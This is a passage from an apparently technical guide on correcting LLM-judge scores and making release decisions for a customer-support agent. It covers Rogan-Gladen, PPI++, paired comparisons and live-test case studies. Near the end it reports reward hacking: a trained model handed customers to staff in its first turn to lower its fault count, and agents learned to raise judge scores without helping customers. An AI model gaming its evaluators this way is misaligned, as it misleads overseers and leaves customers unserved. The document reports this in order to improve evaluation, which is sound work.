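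Trying many thresholds and keeping the most convenient one also weakens the guarantee, because an unsafe one may look safe by chance. The airline can avoid this by testing thresholds in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure, requiring stronger evidence for each threshold, or testing the chosen one on new labels.

Even a valid guarantee covers only the average error rate, measured against the human labels. If 5% of traces are violations, a judge that confidently passes everything meets a 5% error target without catching any of them. The airline should therefore set a separate, much lower limit for errors among accepted passes, and send cases such as large refunds to people regardless of the judge's confidence. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the accepted verdicts, because they would otherwise never see the judge's most confident mistakes.

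## Correcting a judge's pass rate for its errors

Once the airline knows its judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can estimate how many traces really comply with the policy. Suppose the judge from the 200-trace example, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, grades 5,000 new traces and passes 80% of them.

Let θ be the true share of compliant traces. The judge's expected pass rate is

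p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

The first term is the compliant traces that the judge passes, and the second is the violations that it passes. For this judge, p = 0.40 + 0.55θ:

| True compliance | Expected pass rate | Error of the raw rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67.5% | 17.5 points too high |
| 70% | 78.5% | 8.5 points too high |
| 80% | 84.0% | 4 points too high |
| 95% | 92.3% | 2.7 points too low |
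| 100% | 95.0% | 5 points too low |

When an agent breaks the policy often, missed violations push the pass rate up. When it rarely does, false fails pull the rate down. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the point where the two errors cancel:

(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity) = 0.40 / 0.45 ≈ 0.89

At any other level of compliance, this judge's raw pass rate is wrong on average, however many traces it grades.

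Solving the first equation for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate, named after two epidemiologists who published it in 1978 for disease screening:

θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

So about 3,636 of the 5,000 traces comply and 1,364 don't. The judge would pass about 3,454 of the compliant traces and 546 of the noncompliant ones, which adds up to the 4,000 passes it gave.

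The formula can return impossible values: if the judge had passed 97% of the traces, the estimate would be 104%. A small excess can be due to chance, and Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at 0 and 100%. A large excess suggests that the error rates don't apply to these traces. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) used the same kind of formula to correct judges' accuracy scores, and 30 of the 35 corrected scores were above 100%. For 28 of those 30, the whole confidence interval was above 100%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

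### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The airline has estimated the pass rate, the sensitivity and the specificity from samples, and each adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues combine them in one formula:

variance = [p(1 − p) / n + (1 − θ)² × specificity(1 − specificity) / m₀ + θ² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity) / m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of traces that only the judge has graded, m₀ the number of labelled violations, m₁ the number of labelled compliant traces, and J is Youden's J.

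| Source of uncertainty | Calculation | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 judged traces | 0.80 × 0.20 / 5,000 | 0.000032 | 5% |
| 40 labelled violations | 0.273² × 0.60 × 0.40 / 40 | 0.000446 | 70% |
| 160 labelled compliant traces | 0.727² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 160 | 0.000157 | 25% |

The values add up to 0.000635. Dividing by 0.55² gives a variance of 0.0021 and a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. The 95% interval is 73% plus or minus 9 points, or 64% to 82%. Lee and colleagues also publish a version for small samples, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group of labels and gives an interval of 63% to 81%.

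Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 40 labelled violations. If the judge graded 50,000 traces instead of 5,000, the margin would shrink only from 9.0 to 8.8 points. With 120 more labelled violations, it would shrink to 6.2.

The raw pass rate looks far more precise, with a margin of 1.1 points, but that margin is centered on a biased estimate. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 judged items and 200 labels. Over 10,000 repetitions, the raw rate's 95% interval almost never contained the true pass rate, except at a few true pass rates where the judge's false passes and false failures nearly cancelled. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

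### Dividing labels between good and bad traces

If the airline can choose how many traces of each kind go into its calibration set, it can narrow the interval without labelling more. Lee and colleagues first label a small pilot set, for example ten good and ten bad outputs, to get rough error rates. They then aim for

m₀ = (1 / pass rate − 1) × √κ × m₁, where κ = (1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)

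The set should contain more violations if the judge often misses them, and fewer if the judge passes nearly everything. For the airline, κ is 0.40 / 0.05 = 8, so m₀ is about 0.71 × m₁. Splitting 200 labels in this ratio gives 83 violations and 117 compliant traces, and reduces the margin from 9.0 to 7.7 points.

The rule is an approximation for judges whose sensitivity and specificity are both close to 1. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) give the exact ratio in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. Here it gives 91 violations and 109 compliant traces. The margin is almost the same, so the airline doesn't need to match these numbers exactly.

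The airline would still have to find 83 violations. If 27% of traces are violations, it would have to read about 300 random traces, and those 300 labels would be enough to estimate the compliance rate to within 5 points without a judge.

Using violations from older agents, or planted ones, would avoid this reading, but the correction is valid only if the judge misses them as often as it misses the current agent's violations. If obvious planted mistakes made the judge's specificity look like 0.80 when it is really 0.60, the corrected pass rate would be 80%, the same as the uncorrected rate, instead of 73%.

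### When people should grade the traces directly

For the airline, 200 labels are more useful for estimating the pass rate directly than for correcting its judge. If people labelled 200 random traces from the 5,000 and ignored the judge, their estimate would have a margin of error of about 6 points, compared with 7.7 points for the best Rogan-Gladen design.

Lee and colleagues calculate when the correction does better than human labels alone, assuming the judge can grade an unlimited number of outputs. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 0.85. At 0.85, the correction does better only when about half of the outputs are good. At 0.90, it does better when between 17% and 83% are good. For an agent whose outputs are good 95% of the time, sensitivity and specificity both need to be about 0.96.

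Few of the judges tested came close to meeting the condition. On pairs of chatbot answers, none of the seven judges met it, though Claude Opus 4.6 came near. On an easier set of comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini met it.

Choi and colleagues found much the same with newer models in October 2026. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, judged each other's answers to multiple-choice questions without seeing the answer key. On text questions, using the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of the 56 pairings of judge and answering model. On questions with images, it did so in none.

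Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers to the text questions, but correcting its verdicts took four times as many human labels as grading a random sample directly. GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right almost as often. Correction worked best when GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, where direct grading needed 1.45 times as many labels as correction did.

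If anything, these results overstate how useful the judges are, because Choi and colleagues left out the work of finding enough wrong answers to label. But their judges had to solve hard exam questions, while the airline's judge is given the policy and the booking data, so it may make fewer errors.

A model can still help people choose which outputs to read. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the confidence it reported and drew a random sample from each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Drawing equal numbers from every group raised the typical error to 4.6 points, because most answers fell into a few large groups.

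### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen estimate uses the human labels only to measure the judge's error rates. If the labelled traces are a random sample of the traffic the airline wants to measure, they also show directly how often the agent complies. Prediction-powered inference uses both kinds of information. The version in common use is from Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*:

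estimate = human pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on unlabelled traces − judge's pass rate on labelled traces)

The estimate starts from the share of labelled traces that people passed. If the judge passes more of the labelled traces than of the others, the labelled sample probably contains too many good traces, and the formula lowers the estimate. The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones:

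λ = Cov(human, judge) / [(1 + n / N) × Var(judge)]

In this formula, n is the number of labelled traces and N is the number of unlabelled ones. The covariance measures how much the two sets of verdicts vary together, and the variance measures how much the judge's own verdicts vary. When λ is 0, the estimate uses only the labels. The original method sets λ to 1, which gives the judge's verdicts full weight and can do worse than the labels alone if the judge is poor.

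Suppose the airline drew its 200 labelled traces at random from the same month as the 5,000. People passed 80% of them and the judge passed 84%. The covariance is 0.76 − 0.80 × 0.84 = 0.088, and the variance of the judge's verdicts over all 5,200 traces is about 0.159, so λ is about 0.53:

0.80 + 0.53 × (0.80 − 0.84) ≈ 0.78

The margin of error is about 4.5 points, compared with 5.5 for the 200 labels alone and 9 for the Rogan-Gladen estimate. The estimates of 73% and 78% could both reflect the same true rate, since the interval around 73% includes 78%.

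Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a way to express this gain in labels:

equivalent labels = n / (1 − r² × N / (n + N))

Here r is the correlation between the human's and the judge's verdicts. For the airline's judge, r² is 0.36, so its 200 labels are equivalent to about 306. Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile if r² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use below 0.2, so this one falls just short of worthwhile. A judge costs so little to run that the airline might still accept a gain of about a hundred labels. Arawjo's software does not apply the correction with fewer than 15 human labels, because λ is itself an estimate and is unreliable in very small samples.

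PPI++ is more precise than Rogan-Gladen whenever its assumptions hold. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that, for pass/fail verdicts in large samples, no standard method is more precise than PPI++ with the best λ, and that even the original version, with λ = 1, is more precise than Rogan-Gladen. PPI++'s advantage is largest for weak judges, because Rogan-Gladen divides by J, while PPI++ reduces λ and relies more on the human labels.

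Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. They used 10% of the human votes as labels, about 41 to 49 per comparison. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen. But those votes alone would give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide, so the judges seem to have added nothing. The judges' J was between 0.14 and 0.46, which puts r² at about 0.2 or lower, roughly where Arawjo would reject them.

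### When the mix of good and bad traces changes

PPI++ needs labels from the same population as the traces it measures. Suppose the airline's calibration set contains 100 compliant traces and 100 violations, while 73% of its real traffic complies and the judge passes 80% of that traffic. PPI++ would estimate compliance at about 60%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 73%, because the number of violations in the set affects the precision of the specificity estimate but not its expected value.

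Lee and colleagues tested this by simulating a system that was right half the time and varying the share of good outputs in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. PPI was biased whenever that share differed from 50%, but Rogan-Gladen was not. The simulated judge had the same error rates on the calibration set and the outputs being graded, as Rogan-Gladen requires.

This assumption can fail even when the judge and its prompt stay the same. If the judge misses half of the violations in cancellations but only a tenth of those in other requests, its overall specificity depends on what share of the violations are in cancellations. Lee and colleagues suggest correcting each group with its own error rates and then averaging the results, weighted by group size.

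The choice of method therefore depends mainly on where the labels come from. For a monthly compliance report, the airline can label a fresh random sample and use PPI++. If it has only an older or deliberately unbalanced labeled set, it can use Rogan-Gladen, provided it has reason to think the judge's error rates still apply. With either method, mistakes in the human labels carry over into the corrected pass rate.

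Tone ratings need more labels than passes and fails because a five-point scale has 20 error rates instead of two, and rare ratings may have too few labels. Lee and colleagues extend Rogan-Gladen to several categories with a table of how often the judge gives each rating for each human rating. In a simulation with six categories, 1,000 items and 200 labels, the judge favoured the middle of the scale and put about 312 items in a category that really contained 250. The correction reduced this to about 265. To estimate only the average rating, the airline can use PPI++ with ratings in place of passes and fails.

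### Comparing two versions of an agent

Airlines usually run these tests to decide whether a new version is better than the old one. If the judge has the same error rates on both, the correction is simple, because the specificity in the numerator cancels out:

true difference = difference in pass rates / J

Suppose both versions handle the same 1,000 cases, and the judge passes 80% of the old version's traces and 84% of the new one's. The corrected improvement is 0.04 / 0.55, or 7.3 percentage points.

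Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the variance of this estimate:

variance = V / (N × J²) + (difference in pass rates)² × [specificity(1 − specificity) / m₀ + sensitivity(1 − sensitivity) / m₁] / J⁴

Here N is the number of cases, and V is the variance of the difference between the two verdicts on the same case. If only the new version passes on 70 cases and only the old version on 30, V is about 0.098 and the margin is 4.1 points, so the improvement is probably between 3 and 11 points. Both versions tend to fail on the same hard cases, so treating the two sets of verdicts as unrelated would wrongly raise the margin to 6.5 points.

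The calculation fails if the judge's error rates differ between the versions. Suppose the new version's explanations for its wrong decisions are more convincing, so the judge's specificity is 0.60 on the old version's traces but 0.40 on the new version's. True compliance falls from 80% to 76%, but the judge's pass rate rises from 84% to 86.6%. Correcting both pass rates with the old version's error rates increases the apparent gain from 2.6 points to 4.7.

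Dividing by a positive J can't change the sign of the difference between two agents' pass rates. If the raw pass rates put two agents in the wrong order, as they did with two of the web agents in "Measuring agreement with people and deciding when to ask one", applying the same correction to both keeps that order and makes the gap look larger.

Fiedler found this with two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which answered multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The judge, Mistral Large, read their reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it was sound. On the biology questions, the judge's J was 0.094 for Gemma and 0.382 for Qwen. Gemma was the better model, with 76.6% of its answers correct compared with Qwen's 71.8%. The shared correction applied the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers to both models.

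| Method | Gemma minus Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result much worse, and its interval lay entirely on the wrong side of zero. Separate labels for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ was the only method to get the sign right, and it used about as many labels in total as the shared correction. But it overestimated Gemma's lead threefold, and its interval missed the true value. PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels when the judge is this weak, so the labelled questions may have favoured Gemma by chance.

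Both answering models are old and small, and a late-2026 judge would probably grade answers to these questions more accurately. But a better judge can still have different error rates on two agents, as the earlier results on self-preference suggest.

### Checking the judge on both versions

Fiedler proposes checking J for each system, with a confidence interval, before trusting a corrected comparison, because a low J makes the estimates unstable. Fiedler also proposes checking ΔJ, the difference between the two systems' values of J. If the confidence interval for ΔJ excludes zero, the two systems need separate error rates. In the biology case, ΔJ was −0.289, with an interval from −0.456 to −0.125.

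Sharing a correction can mislead even when the interval for ΔJ includes zero. On the maths questions, ΔJ was −0.119, with an interval from −0.253 to 0.016. The true difference between Gemma and Qwen was only 0.3 points, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. An airline with 160 compliant traces and 40 violations for each version could estimate ΔJ only to within about 0.22, so it could easily miss the drop of 0.20 in the example above.

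ΔJ can also be zero when the error rates have changed. Fiedler's formula for the bias shows why:

bias = (θ × ΔJ − Δspecificity) / J

θ is the true compliance of the version that borrows the other's error rates, and J is the value for the version they came from. If the judge is simply stricter with the new version, its specificity might rise by 0.10 and its sensitivity fall by 0.10. J stays the same, but the shared correction makes the new version look 18 points worse than it is. The airline should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately as well as J.

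A judge's pass rates can also be far off even when the difference between them is about right. On the law questions, Gemma answered 33.4% correctly and Qwen 30.8%, a difference of 2.6 points. Mistral Large, as the judge, passed 72.3% of Gemma's answers and 69.8% of Qwen's, a difference of 2.5 points. The two differences nearly match because the judge happened to overstate both models' rates by about 39 points.

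Fiedler finds PPI++ with separate labels for each system the most dependable of these methods. It needs more labels, and it may not detect small differences. With 200 random labels for each version and a judge like the airline's, the margin of error for the difference would be about 6 points if the two samples are independent, so an improvement of 3 points would usually go undetected. Labelling both versions on the same cases normally narrows the margin.

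Testing a judge's raw scores for significance can show a false difference between systems even when the judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations with ratings from 1 to 5, this risk was greatest when the usual agreement measures were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call almost perfect. This is probably because such a judge makes few random errors, so even a slight bias toward one system becomes statistically significant. For pass/fail verdicts, a higher kappa reduced the risk but didn't remove it. Arawjo provides corrected versions of nine common significance tests, which kept the rate of false alarms near the intended 5% when people had labelled a random sample.

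### What to report

Fiedler ends with a checklist for reporting judge scores. Adapted to the airline, and with the selection of labels added, a report should contain:

- The raw pass rate and the corrected rate, with the method of correction.
- How many compliant traces and violations people labelled, how the airline selected them, and which agent version produced them.
- The judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, with confidence intervals.
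- A confidence interval for the corrected rate and the sources of chance that it covers, such as the choice of judged traces, the choice of labelled traces and variation between runs of the judge.
- For a comparison, the error rates on each version, ΔJ with its interval, whether both versions handled the same cases, and whether they share labels.

For the 5,000 traces, the airline could write: "The judge passed 80% of the traces. After a Rogan-Gladen correction, estimated compliance is 73% (95% interval 64% to 82%, allowing for sampling error in both the judged and the labelled traces). We estimated the judge's error rates from 160 compliant traces and 40 violations by the same agent version. Sensitivity was 0.95 (0.90 to 0.97), specificity 0.60 (0.45 to 0.74) and J 0.55 (0.39 to 0.71)." A manager who needs to know whether compliance is above 75% can't tell from these data. Fiedler advises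 making a weaker claim in such cases instead of looking for the method that gives the most favourable number.

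## From golden-set scores to release decisions

Suppose the airline has run a new version of its agent on the golden set and must decide whether to release it. The average score alone is a poor guide, because a version that answers baggage questions a little better but sometimes refunds the wrong customers can have a higher average than the old one. Before anyone sees the results, the airline should decide which failures block a release, which scores may fall slightly, and by how much.

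### Failures that block a release

Some failures are unacceptable however good the other scores are, such as cancelling a partly flown trip or showing one customer another's booking. A coded check can block a release by itself, but a person should confirm any blocking failure that only the judge reports. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 wrongly fails about 10 of 200 compliant traces, so requiring zero judge-reported failures would block nearly every version.

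An agent can pass every golden-set case and still fail in deployment. If it makes no forbidden cancellation in 200 randomly chosen cancellation cases, its true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. At 6,000 cancellation conversations a month, that rate would mean 90 forbidden cancellations.

Testers can check a release gate by breaking the agent on purpose. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) did this with a system that handles support tickets. Removing key safety constraints from the prompt cut the policy pass rate by 97 percentage points on one set of tickets and 93 on another, and the gate blocked the agent in both cases. The gate also blocked a version with a biased routing prompt, although its policy pass rate on IT tickets fell by only 2 points. That drop is about one ticket out of the 60 in the test, and a limit that tight may also block versions that are no worse.

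A release gate's own record can't show that the gate works. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) reports 36 promotions and two rollbacks over four weeks, and no promoted build triggered a rollback later. Because the same gate was also used for the later decisions, a fault it can't detect would not have appeared in this record.

### A two-point drop on 200 cases

For the remaining scores, the airline might tolerate a drop of up to three points. It runs both versions on the same 200 cases:

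| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 154 | 16 | 170 |
| Old version fails | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 166 | 34 | 200 |

The pass rate falls from 85% to 83%. Only the 28 cases with different results show which version did better, and the old version won 16 of them. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 57% of the time. The margin of error for the difference is

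1.96 × √[(28/200 − 0.02²) / 200] ≈ 0.052

so the true change probably lies between a drop of 7 points and a gain of 3.

The drop is within the noise, but the true drop could be as large as 7 points, which would exceed the airline's tolerance, so the result doesn't show that the new version is safe. If the two versions still differed on the same share of cases, the airline would need about 600 cases to reduce the margin of error to 3 points. It can also have someone read the 28 pairs of traces. If most of the 16 losses involve the same clause, the developers have probably found a real fault.

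*AgentAssay* (2026) reports a regression only if the drop is both statistically significant and larger than a chosen minimum. This prevents false alarms over tiny differences in very large tests, but it can miss real regressions on a small set. In a comparison like the one above, a significance test would miss a true drop of five points about half the time. Testing many clauses separately raises the risk of false alarms, because each test can produce one.

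Developers may want to rerun only the cases that a change seems to affect. Gupta and colleagues say that changing one step of a routine doesn't require retesting the entire prompt. But *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) points out that a change to a language-model agent doesn't directly show which test questions it affects. A partial run is useful during development, but the airline should run the whole set before a release.

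### Running each case several times

Suppose 150 of the 200 cases always pass, 10 always fail, and the other 40 each pass half the time. If the airline tests the same agent twice, the second score will be at least two percentage points lower about 22% of the time. Running every case five times in each test reduces the standard error of the difference between the two scores from 2.2 points to 1.0. The 1,000 runs in each test still cover only 200 different cases, so the airline can't analyse them as if they were 1,000 separate customers.

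Im avoids this mistake by calculating one difference per task. Each task ran three times with safeguards and three times without, and the difference is the number of successes without them minus the number with them. If the safeguards had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. A program therefore flips the signs at random 20,000 times and counts how often the total is as extreme as the real one. In one group of airline runs, the agent changed data too early only without the safeguards in 11 runs and only with them in 4. Chance alone would produce a result this extreme about 12% of the time, even though the improvement looks large.

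Repeated runs also help find blocking failures. If a failure occurs in 20% of runs, a single run will miss it 80% of the time, while five runs will all miss it 33% of the time.

### When a judge picks the better version

These calculations assume that the verdicts are right. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared release decisions based on judges with decisions based on software tests. The study covered 20 pairs of successive coding agents on 250 programming tasks, with GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol as judges. The judge and the tests led to different decisions in 11 of the 60 comparisons. In eight of these, the judge's scores showed a significant improvement but the test results were inconclusive. The tests slightly favoured the new version in six of the eight, so the judges often favoured the right version but with too much confidence. For one pair, though, the tests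 showed a drop of 0.4 points, while two judges' scores rose by 8.0 and 9.6.

Judges also accepted faulty code more often when it came from a stronger agent. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and this leniency averaged 0.82. A more capable version of an agent may therefore make mistakes that are harder to spot.

In retail support tasks from *τ-bench*, GPT-4o reached the right database state 9.0 points less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the judge, GPT-6 Sol, scored GPT-4o 17.8 points higher. Under the policy, an agent should not call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, which the database check does not measure. The rule accounted for nearly a third of the judge's reasons for rejecting Claude's successful conversations. The judge may have applied the policy correctly, but a developer using its scores to find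 out which agent resolved more cases would have picked the wrong one. Separate scores for each policy clause would have revealed the cause.

Close comparisons are also the hardest. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) had simulated customers talk to 25 agent configurations and compared a judge's scores with the agents' success rates on *τ²-Bench*. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, ranked the agents well overall, with a correlation of 0.94. But when two success rates were less than 10 points apart, it scored the worse agent higher in 31% of pairs (chance would be 50%), compared with under 1% when the gap was wide. Noise in the success rates may explain some of these errors. Averaging four judges didn't help. Making no choice when the gap in the judge's scores was within its sampling noise cut the error rate to 14.8% on the remaining pairs.

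A paired audit can settle some of these cases. People label both versions' traces on the same random sample of cases, and the airline uses the labels to estimate the difference between the versions. Li simulated such audits on the coding tasks, using the software tests as labels. With 80 tasks, the 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the true difference about 94% of the time, compared with 80% for intervals based only on a judge. Adding the judge's verdicts to the labels narrowed the interval only from 14.9 points to 14.2, so it saved few labels. Correcting the new version's score with the judge's error rates on the old version raised the average error from 3.8 points to 19.5.

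### Nubank's live tests

A version of an agent can score higher than others on the golden set and still disappoint customers. Nubank tested this with ten versions of its card-delivery agent, giving each 1% of traffic at first and then more. Gupta and colleagues compared them with a baseline that could only search a knowledge base and transfer customers to staff.

The reported gains were 37 points in the agent's net promoter score (the share of customers who would strongly recommend the service minus the share who would not) and 29 percentage points in the self-service rate (the share of requests resolved without staff). The two versions that improved most offline, with 20 to 25 points fewer failures on the judge's questions, also had the largest satisfaction gains. A version with almost no offline improvement had almost no gain in satisfaction.

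This is good evidence that the team's development process worked, but weaker evidence that the judge's scores predict satisfaction. There are only about ten versions, all for one kind of request. Nubank had used the same scores to exclude weak versions, so nobody knows whether customers would have liked some of those. The versions also gained routines, delivery data, shorter replies and the ability to reissue cards, and any of these could have lowered the failure rate and, separately, pleased customers. One change sent frustrated customers to staff, which can raise the agent's satisfaction score by itself, but it can't explain the whole result because self-service rose too.

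The comparison between the versions built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 is cleaner, because the team mainly changed the model and added an instruction to call tools first. The GPT-5 version did better on every judge question except conciseness and had better live results.

Nubank used the same process for four more agents:

| Agent | Change in satisfaction score | Satisfaction compared with human staff | Change in self-service rate |
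|---|---|---|---|
| Debt management | +40 | −23.6 | +2.9 |
| Card management | +38.3 | −1.1 | +4.8 |
| Card delivery | +37 | −10 | +29 |
| Product explanations | +12.3 | −6.2 | −1.5 |
| Credit limits | +4.5 | −7.1 | +7.5 |

Satisfaction rose for all five agents, but the size of the offline improvement poorly predicted how much. The debt agent's failure rate fell by only 3.5 points, while its satisfaction score rose by 40. For the credit-limit agent, failures to use account details fell by 15 points and failures of empathy by 11, but satisfaction rose by only 4.5.

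A conversation can also satisfy a customer without completing her task. In the study by Bodhwani and colleagues, three people rated 150 of the simulated conversations. The agent had failed the customer's task in 23 of the 40 they rated as satisfying, about the same share as in the whole sample. A survey sent straight after a chat could miss problems that a real customer might notice later, such as a refund that never arrived. The airline should track reversed refunds and repeat contacts as well as ratings.

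### Offline scores and randomised experiments at Meta

The largest test of offline scores comes from a general-purpose assistant. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, compared offline predictions with 27 randomised experiments at Meta, which included 489 comparisons between a candidate and the version in use. The method works in three steps:

1. Each candidate answers 4,832 fixed prompts from past conversations.
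2. A classifier estimates how likely the user is to return within six hours.
3. A formula combines the change in this score with three other features, including whether the candidate model belongs to a higher or lower capability tier, and predicts the change in engagement over a week.

The researchers fixed the formula and then tested it on later experiments. The table covers 113 comparisons from eight of those experiments. A prediction counts as correct if the live result was significant in the predicted direction.

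| Comparisons | Method | Predictions of a change | Correct | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 113 | Classifier alone | 72 | 24 | 31 |
| All 113 | Full formula | 75 | 58 | 0 |
| 78 in the same tier | Classifier alone | 40 | 23 | 0 |
| 78 in the same tier | Full formula | 42 | 25 | 0 |
| 35 in different tiers | Classifier alone | 32 | 1 | 31 |
| 35 in different tiers | Full formula | 33 | 33 | 0 |

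The other predictions were for comparisons whose live results were inconclusive. The formula's F1 score, which penalizes both wrong predictions and missed changes, was 81.1%, compared with 34.3% for the classifier. Nearly all of that advantage came from comparisons between tiers. Within a single tier, where a company usually stays when it revises a prompt, the formula's advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

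Meta's five other offline evaluators, a mix of judges and rule-based checkers, did worse. On a shared set of 157 comparisons, their F1 scores ranged from 0% to 46.7%, while the formula scored 72.4%. Even if a judge seems sensible, its scores may therefore be of little use for predicting live results until someone has compared the two.

Engagement is a poor target for a support agent because a customer who comes back within six hours may still have the same problem. Li and colleagues stress that engagement is not the same as user welfare and recommend using the predictions only to choose which candidates to test live. *A/B Agent* (2026) also found a correlation of 0.668 between a model's offline scores and live results, but it scored business strategies instead of support agents.

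### Simulation, inspection and live comparison in CARE

The food-delivery company Keeta combines several of these checks. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe how it trained its own support model to replace GPT-5.4. Each new version goes through four stages:

1. It handles 559 simulated cases written from the current policy. A case passes if the agent takes the required steps, does nothing forbidden and reaches the right final state.
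2. A model-based inspection looks for bad decisions in the resulting traces, including faults in language and service.
3. If the average of the simulation pass rate and the share of traces without a confirmed fault is at least as high as the deployed version's, the new version serves some real customers alongside GPT-5.4.
4. A person approves the release.

Live satisfaction in this table is the share of ratings with four or five stars, compared with GPT-5.4 over the same period.

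| Version | Simulated cases passed | Traces with a confirmed fault | Combined score | Live satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 93.00% | 6.42% | 93.29 | −4.57 points |
| V1 | 93.12% | 4.35% | 94.39 | −8.02 points |
| V2 | 94.58% | 4.72% | 94.93 | −4.87 points |
| V3 | 95.30% | 4.47% | 95.42 | −3.13 points |
| V4 | 95.17% | 4.11% | 95.53 | +0.34 points |
| V5 | 94.10% | 1.97% | 96.07 | +1.73 points |

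The combined offline score rose with every new version, and live satisfaction improved with each one except V1, which was further behind GPT-5.4 than V0 was. Few customers left ratings, so that decline may be due to chance. The correlation between the last two columns is 0.71, but six pairs of unrelated numbers would show a correlation at least this strong about 11% of the time.

The live result for V5 is also uncertain. Its reported p-value of 0.47 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 3 points below GPT-5.4 to 6 points above it. If about 80% of ratings are good, a live test needs about 6,300 ratings per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference.

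Averaging two scores can also hide a loss on one behind a gain on the other. V5 passed fewer simulated cases than V4 but had a higher combined score. An airline that uses such an average still needs separate limits on failures that should block a release.

### How the method wears out

A golden set becomes less useful as developers use it to make choices. Suppose they test 20 equally good prompts on the 40 unpredictable cases described above. Each prompt's true pass rate is 85%, but the best of the 20 will score about 88% by luck. Developers who read the failed cases and write instructions for them will raise the score further without necessarily helping other customers.

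The remedy is a hidden set that developers can't read and that the airline uses only for release candidates. Developers should see only the overall result and any blocking failures, because detailed feedback would soon turn it into another development set. The argument for a hidden set is mainly statistical, since a score can't reflect tuning to cases that nobody used. Keeta keeps the failures it trains on out of its tests, but it also chose V5 from four training methods by their scores on the same 559 cases. V5 led the runner-up by only 0.27 points, so its score may be slightly too high.

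As PROBE's training results suggest, an agent can also learn to raise its judge scores instead of helping the customer. One of Keeta's other training methods produced a model that handed customers to staff in its first turn. It had confirmed faults in only 1.88% of traces, fewer than V5, because it made so few decisions. Jiang and colleagues caught the problem because the model passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases. An agent is less likely to score well by accident on two measures that reward different things, but it can still exploit a weakness they share.

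The alarm described earlier, which has the judge regrade a fixed set of labelled outputs, can't detect this problem because, as Li explains, it shows whether the judge is stable but not whether it grades the new agent correctly. To check that, people have to label some of the new version's traces, including ones the judge passed.

Policies and customers also change. When the policy changes, Keeta automatically rewrites its simulated cases and runs every candidate on the new set. Scores from before and after the change aren't comparable, so the deployed version has to run on the new set too. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge they haven't measured how well a deployed version follows a policy revised after its training.

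For other changes, the airline can add a fresh random sample of conversations each month and keep some older cases to check for known failures. OpenAI's forecasts were less accurate with older conversations, which supports adding recent ones. Meta's results suggest that the link between offline and live scores also needs regular checks, since the classifier's F1 score was 75.8% on earlier experiments but 0% and 34.3% on the next two batches.

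Bodhwani and colleagues recommend repeating the full check not on fixed dates but when the judge, the simulated customer or the range of agents changes, or when two candidates are close. That saves work, but customers can change without any of these events, so the airline should also audit a small sample every month. Reading 80 cases for two versions takes about eight hours at three minutes per trace. If the versions differ as often as in the 200-case example, the margin of error is about 8 points, so an audit of this size can reveal only a large decline.
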